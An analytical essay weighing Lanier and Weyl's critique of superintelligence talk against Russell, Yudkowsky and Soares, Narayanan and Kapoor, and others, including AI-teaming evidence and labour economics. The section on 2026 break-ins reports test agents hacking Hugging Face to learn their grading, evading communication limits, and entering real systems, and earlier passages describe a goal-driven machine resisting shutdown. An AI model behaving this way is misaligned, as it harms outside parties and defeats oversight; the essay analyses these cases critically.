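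Researchers are also finding ways to turn some judgments into verifiable tasks. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) looks at points in a long task where an agent could go in either of two directions, and uses the eventual outcome to label the better one. When a model trained to make these choices advised a second agent, that agent's success rate rose from 14.6% to 33.7%. The rubrics that professionals write for AI companies serve a similar purpose, but someone still has to decide what belongs in a rubric, and a model trained on it will learn to produce what its writer prefers.

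Lanier and Weyl were right that self-trainable problems are "rare and not representative", in the sense that most of what people do all day, such as nursing or running a school, probably still has no quick and reliable checker. But a small class of problems can matter a great deal. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the proof's methods should extend to "anything you can definitely test". He worried that this includes whether an AI system has become better at building AI systems. Williams considers the opposite possibility, that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Both could turn out to be true, at least for a while, since better AI research might eventually produce models that can handle tasks like planning a wedding.

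### Do people with AI beat AI alone?

Lanier and Weyl added that even on precisely defined problems, "human teams using so-called AI resources usually outperform AI by itself". They gave chess as an example, and for some years the claim was true of it. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov helped introduce "advanced chess", in which each player could consult a computer. In 2005 an online tournament allowed any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who had computers of their own. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with the machine mattered more than strength at chess.

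Chess programs have since become so strong that people have little to add. Top correspondence chess players, who may use any program and take days over a move, now draw nearly all their games against each other. It was already doubtful in 2020 that a person could usually improve on the best program's moves.

The evidence from other kinds of work is mixed. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in a 2024 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when the task was to create something or when people were better at the task than the AI. It tended to do worse when the task was to make a decision or when the AI was better.

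A medical trial published the same year shows how this can happen. Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors descriptions of difficult cases and let half of the doctors use GPT-4 as well as their usual sources. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

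When a program is more accurate than a person, the person can improve its results only by recognizing when it is wrong. Suppose a program gets 90 of 100 cases right and a doctor overrules it in 15, correcting 5 mistakes but rejecting 10 right answers. Together they get only 85 right. The doctor might do better after practising with the program, but most of the experiments gave people little chance to do so.

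The Riemann proof is better evidence for Lanier and Weyl. In the statement Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge describes steering the work toward two ideas that had succeeded in a simpler setting, and finding the right place to apply them. After that, "Claude began to leave me in awe". In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) argues that no current AI could have done it without such guidance. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a mathematician who blogs as Persiflage (2026) was less sure how to divide the credit between Alpöge's skill and better models with more computing power, and suspected both played a part.

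To settle this, someone would have to run the same model with the same computing power but without Alpöge. A weaker comparison comes from October 2026, when OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems. Torres cites a report in *Quanta* that most came from a single prompt. So a model can often solve an open problem without expert guidance, though Alpöge probably made a difference on the hardest one. That is a much smaller role for people than "usually outperform" implies, and it may shrink as models improve.

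### One brain against all the world's computers

Lanier and Weyl also wrote that, by some estimates, a single human mind has more computing capacity than all the world's computers combined. They thought this was unlikely to change dramatically soon, because processors were improving more slowly.

Nobody knows how to measure a brain's computing capacity directly, and published estimates differ by a factor of billions. Researchers usually express them in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is a calculation such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match what a brain does, and put the chance that it takes more than 10^21 at under 10%. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had instead estimated how much it would take to simulate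 a brain at different levels of detail. Their estimates ranged from 10^18 FLOP/s for a simple model of its neurons firing to 10^25 and beyond for a model that includes the chemistry of each cell.

Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the AI chips sold by then were equivalent to more than 15 million Nvidia H100s. One H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at the precision commonly used for training, so together they could perform about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s. The table shows that total divided by each estimate for the brain.

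| Estimate for one brain | FLOP/s | Brains equal to the world's AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10^15 | 15 million |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, neurons firing | 10^18 | 15,000 |
| Carlsmith, very probably enough | 10^21 | 15 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, with cell chemistry | 10^25 | 0.0015 |

The claim is therefore false today unless the chemistry inside each cell counts as computation. It was probably also false in 2020. Martin Hilbert and Priscila López calculated in *Science* in 2011 that the world's general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second in 2007, and that this capacity had been growing by 58% a year. At that rate it would have passed 2 × 10^21 by 2020, more than Carlsmith thought a brain was likely to need. Lanier and Weyl were right that individual processors were improving more slowly, but companies made up for this by designing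 chips for AI and buying millions of them.

Even a correct figure would have given their argument little support. Deep Blue beat Kasparov with about 10^10 FLOP/s, far less than any estimate for a brain, and a large amount of computing power would not help a company that didn't know how to use it. The brain's real advantage is efficiency. It runs on about 20 watts, while 15 million H100s would draw around 10 gigawatts. It also learns from far less language. A child has heard perhaps 100 million words by age 13, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on roughly 270,000 times as many.

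## Does it matter what we call a machine that can act on its own?

The main reply to Lanier and Weyl from people who expect superhuman AI is that what a machine does depends on its abilities and goals, and a better name changes neither. A program that can prove new theorems will prove them whether people call it an intelligence or a collaboration. They are right about the machine itself, but its name can affect what people connect it to and how far they trust it, for better or worse.

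### Drones and the people who fly them

In "The Myth Of AI", Lanier imagined that somebody had worked out how to 3-D print a small, cheap drone that could fly up to a person and kill them. He thought it made no difference whether teenagers or terrorists printed the drones in large numbers and killed people at random, or a computer program took over the printers and did the same. The harm comes from the actuator, the part of a system that acts on the physical world. With enough drones, he added, even a random process could do as much damage.

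Lanier concluded that society has to stop cheap killing machines from spreading, whoever might direct them. He accused people in technology of escaping from this uncomfortable political problem into fantasies about AI.

Some of this is good advice. A company that makes DNA to order can check whether an order contains part of a dangerous virus, and the check works equally well against a terrorist, a careless student and an AI agent. But taking away an actuator solves the problem only if whoever was using it cannot find another. This is easy to miss in Lanier's example, where the controller has almost nothing to do because killing at random takes no planning. If the police seized every printer that can make the drones, a random process would stop and the teenagers might give up, but a program that planned better than the police would look for another weapon, perhaps one that nobody had thought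 to guard.

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, answered Lanier in a footnote to MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014). He compared Lanier's view to saying that humans rule the planet because of our actuators, such as hands, rather than our intelligence. Chimpanzees also have hands, and they are stronger than we are.

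The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, points out that people's bodies and brains have changed little since prehistoric times, while knowledge and tools have enormously increased their power over the world. So intelligence does not bring power by itself, or at least not quickly. The comparison is good but incomplete, because people used their intelligence to make those tools, and an AI agent would start with modern ones. It can already send messages, write software and spend money over the internet.

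Software can also do serious damage without much intelligence or any control over physical machinery. Muehlhauser mentioned Knight Capital, an American trading firm whose automated system nearly bankrupted it in 2012, faster than any person could react. The firm lost about $440 million in 45 minutes.

### A goal with something left out

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, called his reply to Lanier and the other contributors "Of Myths and Moonshine". The title refers to the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933. The next day, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell used the episode to show how quickly experts can be proved wrong when they call something impossible, not to prove that AI was dangerous.

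Russell rejected many of the usual arguments for alarm, including those based on Moore's Law or on machines that suddenly become conscious and evil. He worried about machines that are good at making decisions that serve the goal people gave them. That goal may not match what people value, and a capable system will tend to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help with almost any task.

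Russell explained the first difficulty with a fact about optimization, the mathematics of finding the best option. If a goal covers only some of the things a system can affect, the system will often push the others to extremes. Suppose a water company needs 100 units of water a day. River water costs $1.00 a unit, well water costs $1.01, and the river carries exactly 100 units a day. If the company tells a program to supply the water as cheaply as possible, the program will take all of it from the river, which costs $100 and leaves the river dry. Taking half from each source would cost only 50 cents more.

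The company cared about the river but did not mention it, so the program will take any amount of river water for any saving, however small. The company can add a rule that at least 40 units must stay in the river. The program will then take exactly 60 units from the river, the most the rule allows, and 40 from the well, for $100.40. If the well supplies a village, the company needs a rule for that too. People can keep adding rules as they notice problems when there are only two pumps, but a system that can act through the internet affects far more things than anyone could list.

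Businesses have used optimization programs like this since the 1950s, and people can see the problem without calling the programs intelligent. A better optimizer makes the problem worse because it is more likely to find the extreme that its owner forgot to rule out. Russell wanted AI researchers to treat matching a system's goals to human values as part of their job, much as fusion researchers treat containment as part of theirs. He did not ask governments to regulate basic research.

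Muehlhauser concentrated on the second difficulty. The psychologist Steven Pinker had asked why clever robots would want to depose their masters, since the urge to dominate comes from our evolution and not from intelligence. MIRI agreed that a system could combine great intelligence with almost any goal, but argued that a machine could threaten people without hatred or ambition. A machine whose only goal was to calculate as many digits of pi as possible would have a reason to take more computers, improve itself, stop people from changing its goal, and get rid of anyone who might switch it off.

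The example depends on the words "as many as possible", because a program that has to calculate a million digits can do so and stop. The language models in today's agents also learned from human writing, unlike a pi-calculating machine, and they often interpret a request much as a sensible person would. We have to run experiments to find out whether they still do this after long training to succeed at difficult tasks, and changing what we call them won't settle it.

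### Lanier and Yudkowsky on consciousness

In a recorded video conversation in 2008, Lanier debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded MIRI under an earlier name. *It's like poetry, they rhyme* transcribes a part about consciousness, in which Lanier compared our knowledge to a continuous field with a single point outside it. The field contains everything we can study by experiment, and the point is experience itself.

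Yudkowsky asked Lanier whether he would gain or lose something if a "super Dennett", or even a "super Lanier", turned up the next day and explained consciousness. Lanier thought the question was absurd. He said he did not know what consciousness was, but "I don't think consciousness works", because he did not think it was a machine. Yudkowsky replied that someone who does not know what a thing is can hardly be certain that nobody will ever explain it. Each thought the other sounded religious and regarded himself as a humanist.

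Lanier argued that consciousness is the one thing that can't be dismissed as an illusion, because somebody would still have to experience the illusion. This may well show that consciousness is unusual, but we can learn very little from it about what a computer can do. The program in the water company would drain the river whether or not it experienced anything.

Whether a machine is conscious matters a great deal to other questions, such as whether people could wrong it by switching it off. It also matters to anyone who welcomes machines taking our place, because a universe full of machines that feel nothing would be a poor successor to this one. Someone who fears being replaced doesn't need to settle whether the machines are conscious. This difference is awkward for Lanier, who treats the two groups as believers in the same myth.

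### Grown, not designed

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, brought the argument up to date in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has roughly four steps:

1. Engineers grow modern AI systems more than they design them, and do not understand what each of a model's internal numbers contributes.
2. Training a system to succeed at long, difficult tasks makes it act as if it wants things. A chess program "wants" to protect its queen in this sense, whether or not it feels anything.
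3. What the system ends up wanting may differ from what its trainers rewarded. Evolution favoured people who liked energy-rich food, and people went on to invent sweeteners that contain almost no energy.
4. A system far more capable than people, with even slightly strange wants, would take the resources people need to live, and people would be unable to stop it.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments should agree to halt the development of superintelligence everywhere.

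Yudkowsky and Soares can accept everything Lanier says about where a model's abilities come from, but they disagree about what follows. Lanier finds it reassuring that a model consists of human expression, because engineers can then explain its behaviour by finding the people it is imitating. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an actress who learns to mimic every drunk in a pub does not end up drunk. Similarly, a system that can predict what millions of different people would write may not resemble any of them.

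The third step needs the most support. Companies test their models and retrain the ones that misbehave, whereas evolution involved no such checks on people's desires. This difference is important, but it doesn't refute the analogy. People's taste for sweetness served them well until factories made sugary food plentiful, and a model might likewise pass every test, then misbehave when it has an option it never had during training.

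The book's title expresses much more certainty than the argument supports. If each of the argument's four steps had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be about 41%. But hardly anyone would board a plane with a 41% chance of crashing, so a reader can reject the certainty and still be very worried.

### Normal or abnormal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay became the best-known alternative to this view. They call AI a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They offer the phrase as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and a recommendation for how to treat it. Their view could therefore turn out to be wrong, unlike Lanier's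 choice of description.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the words "intelligence" and "superintelligence" have confused the subject, and they propose to talk about capability and power instead. Capability is what a system can do, and power is its ability to change the world around it. The fear of superintelligence is then that very capable systems will gain a great deal of power and that people will lose control of them. Those who expect superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep such systems from gaining power, so they concentrate on alignment, making sure that a powerful system acts in people's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor want to keep systems from gaining that power, with audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and the security rule that a program should have access only to what its task requires.

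Their essay shows that the word "intelligence" matters little. They removed it, as Lanier and Weyl might recommend, and still expressed the same fear in plainer language. They are less afraid than Yudkowsky because they disagree with him about how much people can control and how far machines will surpass people who have machines to help them.

Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI. Computers far outperform people at chess partly because they are faster, but few jobs need such speed. In many other areas, they think chance limits how well anyone can perform, and that people are already close to that limit. They predict AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

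The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group accepts that intelligence has no exact scale. Size has no exact scale either, since a snake may be longer than a person but also thinner. A jumbo jet is still larger than a person. Similarly, nobody can say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew.

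The group also sees no reason to think the best human performance is the best possible. The most skilled person in a village usually loses to the most skilled person in a large city, who loses to the world champion. Forecasting has improved. From the 1980s on, the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified "superforecasters" who did better than the experts before them, and later methods of combining forecasts did better again. Someone writing about the limits of forecasting in 1980 would probably have set them too low.

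This is a good answer to anyone who calls superintelligence meaningless, but it doesn't show how much room for improvement remains in a particular task. Nobody will ever predict more than half of fair coin tosses, however intelligent they are, and elections are somewhere between coin tosses and chess in how much intelligence helps. A system that was good enough at finding weaknesses in software might be dangerous even if it couldn't predict elections.

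The two sides also disagree about how quickly people will adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor note that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They argue that hospitals have good reason to be slow, because a widely used program for detecting sepsis missed two thirds of cases in practice. The AI Futures Project answers that doctors did not wait for their hospitals, and cites a study in which 76% of them used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. It expects the pace to depend on the least cautious users, above all the AI companies themselves, which could use AI to build better AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such improvement to be gradual. The AI Futures Project agrees, but argues that gradual change can still be dangerously fast.

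The disagreement about control is partly about timing. The AI Futures Project thinks measures of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor recommend are valuable while AI is near human level, but doubts they would work against far more capable AI. It compares the problem to espionage. An intelligence agency locks its doors and protects its computers, but it also has to find out whether its own employees are working for the enemy.

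To settle this, people would have to find out whether AI research speeds up as machines do more of it, and whether the controls keep working. Choosing between "normal" and "abnormal" would not answer either question. In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues founded a research organization to study such questions, including the prospects for AI that improves itself. They still expect people and institutions to set the pace of change. They also want alignment to be only one of many defences, with much more attention to resilience, a society's ability to withstand damage and recover.

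### The break-ins of 2026

During 2026, AI agents under test broke into outsiders' computer systems. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that, in the most prominent case, hundreds of OpenAI agents got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to try to find out how the test was grading them. Other agents used an old wiki to communicate with one another, although the test restricted this. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (September 2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models entered real systems during security tests.

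These are clear examples of autonomous action. People chose to run the tests but not to have the agents break in. The agents did so even though they had learned from human writing, and nearly everyone who wrote about breaking into other people's computers knew that it was wrong. The incidents do not show that any agent wanted power or was close to superintelligent.

Safety researchers have mostly treated the incidents as a failure of alignment. Anthropic judged its own models' behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

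One can also attribute those cases to human error. People ordered the models to attack a target, Anthropic wrongly told the models that they were in a simulation, and someone misconfigured the test so that it was connected to the internet. On this account, an ordinary security engineer would start by fixing the test's configuration.

Both accounts identify a real cause. The models could not have reached any real system if the company had set up the test correctly, and the wrong setting would have done little harm if they had stopped when they saw signs that the system was real. Companies can fix their tests more easily than their models' judgment. But the model's judgment matters more when customers use agents for their intended work, on real systems with real passwords, because mistakes there can harm people directly.

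The human mistake explains less of the Hugging Face case. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the agents were looking for information about how they were being graded, and no misconfiguration gave them that aim. They behaved rather like the program that emptied the river to get cheap water, except that they used another company's servers to get a good score.

Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, objects that reporters' terms for these events, such as "sandbox breakouts" and "rogue agency", make a fault in software sound like a rebellion. Sinha similarly objects to "hallucination", the usual word for a chatbot's false statements. The word suggests a mind that normally perceives the truth and has briefly lost touch with it, but the model produces true and false sentences by the same process. A lawyer who understood this might check every citation, not only the ones that look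 odd.

"Rogue" probably does mislead people, but so can "misconfiguration", which suggests that the right setting would have solved everything. It would be plainer to say that a program entered another company's servers without permission because this helped it with its task. That company would need its security team to respond whichever description we used.

Archer (2026) makes a more ambitious objection in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, an essay with Nobel Suhendra, which argues that the idea of a rogue superintelligence contradicts itself. A truly general intelligence would, like a person, notice when an instruction had become absurd and question it. The essay argues that language models cannot do this because they only extend a story that is already under way, and that the incidents therefore show the limits of their generality.

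This may be a fair account of what went wrong in some of the tests, but the danger remains, as the essay accepts. An agent that can break into a server but cannot question its plan is dangerous. An agent may also understand an instruction and still not follow its spirit, just as a tax lawyer may know exactly what Parliament intended and still advise a client to use the loophole.

### What Lanier and Weyl can say in return

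Lanier told UnHerd in 2023 that he thought people could use AI to destroy themselves, and he described himself as "not anti-doomist". But he objects to the picture of AI as a new creature because he thinks that picture leaves people with fewer choices. That spring, thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest training runs for six months. Lanier refused to sign because, he said, the letter "still mystified the technology". He asked how anyone would know which regulations were good, or even how to define harm, if AI is an alien.

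People have regulated creatures for centuries. They license dangerous dogs, quarantine cattle and keep tigers behind two sets of gates, without first settling what these animals experience. Seeing AI as something like a new species hasn't stopped people from proposing ways to control it either. They have proposed treaties, limits on computer chips and ways to monitor agents at work, though some of these may be bad ideas.

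Lanier is more convincing about the people who use AI. He said that something really bad becomes more likely if a company tells its customers that a chatbot is an intelligent companion they can trust and even date. That could be true even if the chatbot's abilities stay the same. Similarly, a manager who thinks of an agent as a brilliant colleague may give it passwords that a sensible person wouldn't give to software.

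Thinking of an agent as a mere tool can also be a mistake. An engineer who does so may leave it running over a weekend with an internet connection, because people don't expect tools to act on their own. The safer description depends on what the machine can do. "Tool" is probably better for a simple chatbot, but for an agent that can get into other people's systems on its own, a description that warns people to expect initiative has obvious advantages, even if it exaggerates the agent's resemblance to a person.

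Weyl's answer is about how engineers build systems as well as how people talk about them. In a talk at Harvard on 19 November 2025, he said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in corporations, democracies and religions, which can do things that no individual can. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he argued that separating digital systems from people makes the systems dangerous, because they lose the feedback that would keep them stable, and less useful, because they don't fit into the way people work.

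The comparison with corporations helps explain the danger. A company's employees can refuse an order, warn a regulator or resign, so a plan that disgusts enough of them is hard to carry out. A company that replaced them with agents that did whatever the plan required would lose this check. Yudkowsky could agree with all of that. The check is also weaker than it sounds, since tobacco companies were run by people and still denied the dangers of smoking for decades.

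Weyl's claim about usefulness is harder to accept, because many customers want agents for their ability to work without supervision. If separated systems were not useful, companies would have little reason to build them and there would be less to fear. Narayanan and Kapoor also want people to stay in control, but in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay they warn against requiring a person to approve every action. Either the person would start approving actions without checking them, or a less careful competitor would win the business. They expect the market to help in other ways, because a badly controlled system makes too many errors to be worth buying. That seems right when the errors hurt the customer, but a customer may never find out that an agent broke into somebody else's servers.

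### Expecting superintelligence and wanting it

Lanier and Weyl defined their target as the belief that machines *can* and *should* replace people. Yudkowsky and Soares share AI enthusiasts' assumption that machines can replace people, but they wrote a book arguing that machines should not.

It helps to separate the beliefs that superintelligence is possible, that it is near, that it is inevitable and that it is desirable, because people often assume that anyone who holds one holds them all.

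In 2014, Muehlhauser thought superintelligence was possible but probably not near. MIRI cited a survey in which leading AI scientists gave, in the median reply, a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070, and Muehlhauser thought it would probably take longer. He wanted researchers to start early because he expected the safety problem to take decades. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notices that claims in the current debate also combine a direction with a speed. Many people in AI safety expect machines to automate AI research, surpass people at nearly every mental task and transform the world, all soon. A reader can accept where AI is heading and doubt that it will get there so quickly.

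Inevitability is the belief that best fits the word "ideology". People who think nobody can stop a technology have little reason to try, so the belief can be self-fulfilling. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) criticizes technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Governments can also use the belief to justify a race. Sinha reports that in September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. Weyl rejects such races altogether, and at Harvard he compared them to two drivers racing toward a wall, where the one who swerves wins.

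Some of those who take superintelligence most seriously want the law to forbid it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and Congress has not passed it. As Reason (November 2026) explained in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, the bill would outlaw superintelligent systems and any system with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department to oversee it. Supporters of the bill have to think superintelligence is possible and undesirable, but not inevitable. They don't have to think it is near, since a law can ban something nobody has done yet, as Britain did when it banned the cloning of human babies in 2001.

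Someone could oppose such a ban without wanting to see people replaced. Narayanan and Kapoor thought in 2025 that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology, partly because they would leave fewer people in control of it.

A law has to name what it forbids, so the choice of words has direct consequences here. Trump wants to call today's most advanced AI "super intelligence". The A.V. Club's *What's behind Hollywood's—and Trump's—obsession with making AI "super"* (2026) describes the change as a distraction from the human problems with AI. If the new name catches on, many voters will think that a ban on superintelligence covers the chatbot on their phone. Reason objects that the bill's list of precursors really would cover existing systems.

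Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Because this would ban an activity, Congress would not have to set a limit on intelligence. It would still have to decide how much AI can help develop new AI, since AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies.

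## Is there a clear line between extending people and replacing them?

Nobody has found a way for a designer to tell in advance whether a tool will extend people or replace them. That depends on what the tool costs, which part of a job it does and how good it becomes, and one tool often extends some people while it replaces others. This is awkward for Lanier and Weyl, who want companies and investors to build technology that extends people instead of technology that replaces them. Weyl tried hardest to explain the difference in a dispute with the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, which began with an essay Weyl published seven months before the one in WIRED.

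### Designs that outsiders can follow

In *Why I Am Not A Technocrat*, Weyl (2019) defined technocracy as the view that experts trained in formal methods should make most policy and "optimize" its results, while the public judges only the outcomes. He objected that every formal model leaves something out, just as a map that showed everything would have to be as large as the country. Experts also tend to come from a narrow part of society, so they overlook things that other people know. If outsiders can't understand a design, they can't point out what is missing until it has done damage.

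Weyl therefore wanted designers to care about three qualities. Optimality is how well a design performs by the standards of its own model. Fidelity is how closely the model matches the world. Legibility is how easily outsiders can understand the design, so that they can criticise it, repair it and put it to new uses. These qualities often conflict, because a more faithful model is usually more complicated. Weyl would give up a little legibility for a large gain in the other two, as long as people could soon learn how the new design worked.

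One of his examples is 99DOTS, a cheap way to check that patients take their tablets. Pushing a tablet out of the pack reveals a hidden phone number, which the patient calls for free. A patient could call without swallowing the tablet, but anybody can see how the scheme works and how it might fail.

Weyl applied the same reasoning to AI alignment. He thought a small group trying to specify good goals for a very powerful AI would leave out something important, as central planners had. He compared their project to asking how to make a brilliant dictator serve the public, when most supporters of democracy would rather not have a dictator. He wanted institutions that stop anyone from gaining so much power, and AI systems whose goals and weaknesses people can see, even if those systems are less efficient as a result.

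Legibility is worth asking for, but it does less than Weyl hoped. *Response to Glen Weyl on Technocracy and the Rationalist Community*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that much of the internet used for security. The code was public, but nobody reported the flaw for about two years. The post also suggests that voters may find a leader's charisma more legible than competence. It objects that alignment researchers already work on making AI systems easier to understand, so Weyl was wrong to call this alien to them.

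### Alexander's reply

In January 2021 Alexander replied with *Contra Weyl On Technocracy*. He thought Weyl had used the word "technocracy" for five separate questions: whether anyone plans a system at all, whether it follows fixed rules or human judgment, how many people decide, whether they listen to experts or to popular opinion, and whether they consult those affected. For example, a person could want fixed rules and also want the public to choose them.

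The question about rules and judgment matters most for technology. Alexander defended rules because they limit what people can do. A university's entrance exam may be biased, but everyone can inspect it and complain. If an admissions officer rejects an applicant out of dislike, only the applicant learns of the rejection. So a formal procedure can be easier to inspect than the human judgment it replaces. Alexander also cited research on diagnosing psychosis, in which a simple formula did better than doctors, and usually better than doctors who could overrule it. Keeping a doctor involved in the decision may therefore benefit the doctor without helping the patient.

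Alexander declined to discuss Weyl's writing on AI, which he thought much worse than the rest. In *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*, Weyl conceded that he knew too little about the rationalists, Alexander's online community centered on Yudkowsky's writing. He added that he designs mechanisms for a living and had meant the essay partly as self-criticism. On AI, he referred Alexander to the WIRED essay and to a paper he was writing with Divya Siddarth.

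### Engelbart or Minsky?

Weyl also claimed that critics of technocracy had pioneered the vast majority of technologies that are useful today. In comments collected in *It's like poetry, they rhyme*, he tried to convey the difference with pairs of names. One pair was Douglas Engelbart and Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research. Engelbart wanted computers to augment human intellect, and in 1968 he demonstrated a system that did much of what a desktop computer does now. Another was Don Norman, who writes about making everyday objects easy to use, and Sam Altman. Weyl also contrasted the internet with GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released the year before.

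When a reader asked Weyl for a formal definition, he replied that the difference was like that between an engineer and a human-centred designer. He had already agreed with Alexander that a more precise definition would be good, but asked whether they should ignore the distinction until somebody had one. His question is fair, since people can tell a hill from a mountain without agreeing on a height. But a vague distinction helps least in disputed cases, which include nearly every AI product.

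Steve Jobs called the computer a bicycle for the mind, because a person on a bicycle uses less energy per kilometre than any animal. A commenter on *It’s like poetry, they rhyme* objected that nobody had firm criteria for telling which machines are bicycles for the mind and which replace it. The post offers a scoring system for people, not machines. Someone gets one point each for believing in the singularity, treating their own discipline as superior to all others, and spending at least half their time on autonomous machines. They lose a point for spending at least half their time on augmenting human intellect. The post calls anyone who scores two or more a "cybernetic totalist".

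The post gives Ray Kurzweil a three. Yet in 1976 Kurzweil introduced a machine that scanned printed pages and read them aloud, so that blind people could read a letter without asking for help. The machine clearly extended its users, but it also did the work of people who had been paid to read to the blind. We can apparently infer little about an invention from its inventor's beliefs, and a tool that extends one person may replace another.

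GPT-3 became an awkward example for Weyl. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was built on an improved version of GPT-3, and by 2025 hundreds of millions of people were using it every week. Weyl had challenged Alexander to name the inventor of an equally important and widely used technology who did not share his kind of criticism. Altman, who was on the side Weyl criticized in one of his pairs, is now an obvious candidate. Weyl also valued technology that people can adapt to purposes its designers never imagined, and people use chatbots for tasks as different as writing poems and preparing tax returns.

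Weyl could reply that GPT-3 was hard to use, and that its successors became popular after OpenAI trained them on people's judgments and gave them a simple chat window. This is a fair point, and close to his advice about design. But the result is only half legible, because anyone can give a chatbot instructions in ordinary language while not even its engineers can fully explain its answers. The same series of models also led to agents that work for hours without a person, so even in hindsight it is hard to say whether GPT-3 was a step toward extending people or replacing them.

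### Complements and substitutes

Economists draw the distinction more exactly. A tool is a *substitute* for a worker if, when the tool becomes cheaper or better, employers want fewer hours of the worker's time at the same wage, and a *complement* if they want more.

Suppose an agency translates contracts. A translator spends 20 hours on each contract at $30 an hour, and a lawyer spends 5 hours checking it at $120 an hour. The agency charges what the work costs, $1,200, and gets 100 orders a month. It then pays $50 per contract for a program that writes a first draft. The translator now needs only 4 hours, the price falls to $770, and orders rise to 150. Later a better version also checks most of the clauses, so the lawyer needs only 1 hour. The price falls to $290 and orders rise to 360.

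| | Price | Orders | Translators' hours | Lawyers' hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No program | $1,200 | 100 | 2,000 | 500 |
| First version | $770 | 150 | 600 | 750 |
| Better version | $290 | 360 | 1,440 | 360 |

The first version of the program substitutes for translators, who lose 70% of their hours, and complements lawyers, who gain 50%. The improved version substitutes for lawyers, who end up with less work than they had before the program existed, and complements translators, who recover much of their lost work because cheaper checking brings in more contracts.

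Translators' total hours are the number of orders multiplied by the hours each order takes. The first version cuts a translator's time per contract to a fifth, so translators lose work unless orders grow at least fivefold. If the lower price had attracted 600 orders instead of 150, translators would have had 2,400 hours of work, more than they started with. The same program would then have been a complement for them. Its designers may have meant it to assist translators in both cases.

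Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support workers whose employer gave them a program that suggested replies. The workers were free to ignore the suggestions, so this was a clear case of assistance. New workers resolved about a third more problems per hour with the program, while the most experienced hardly improved. But an employer might reasonably conclude from this that it no longer needs to pay extra for experience.

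David Autor and Neil Thompson found in a 2025 paper, *Expertise*, that the effect also depends on which tasks a machine takes away. Computers took over routine work from accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks were left with the harder parts of their job, and their wages rose while their numbers fell. Inventory clerks lost the parts that had required skill, so more people could do the job, and their wages fell while their numbers rose. It is hard to say which group computers extended.

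The economic test has two weaknesses as a guide to design. Its result is known only after customers and employers have responded, and it measures effects only on workers, not on users. By this test, Kurzweil's reading machine was a substitute for paid readers, which leaves out what blind people valued about it.

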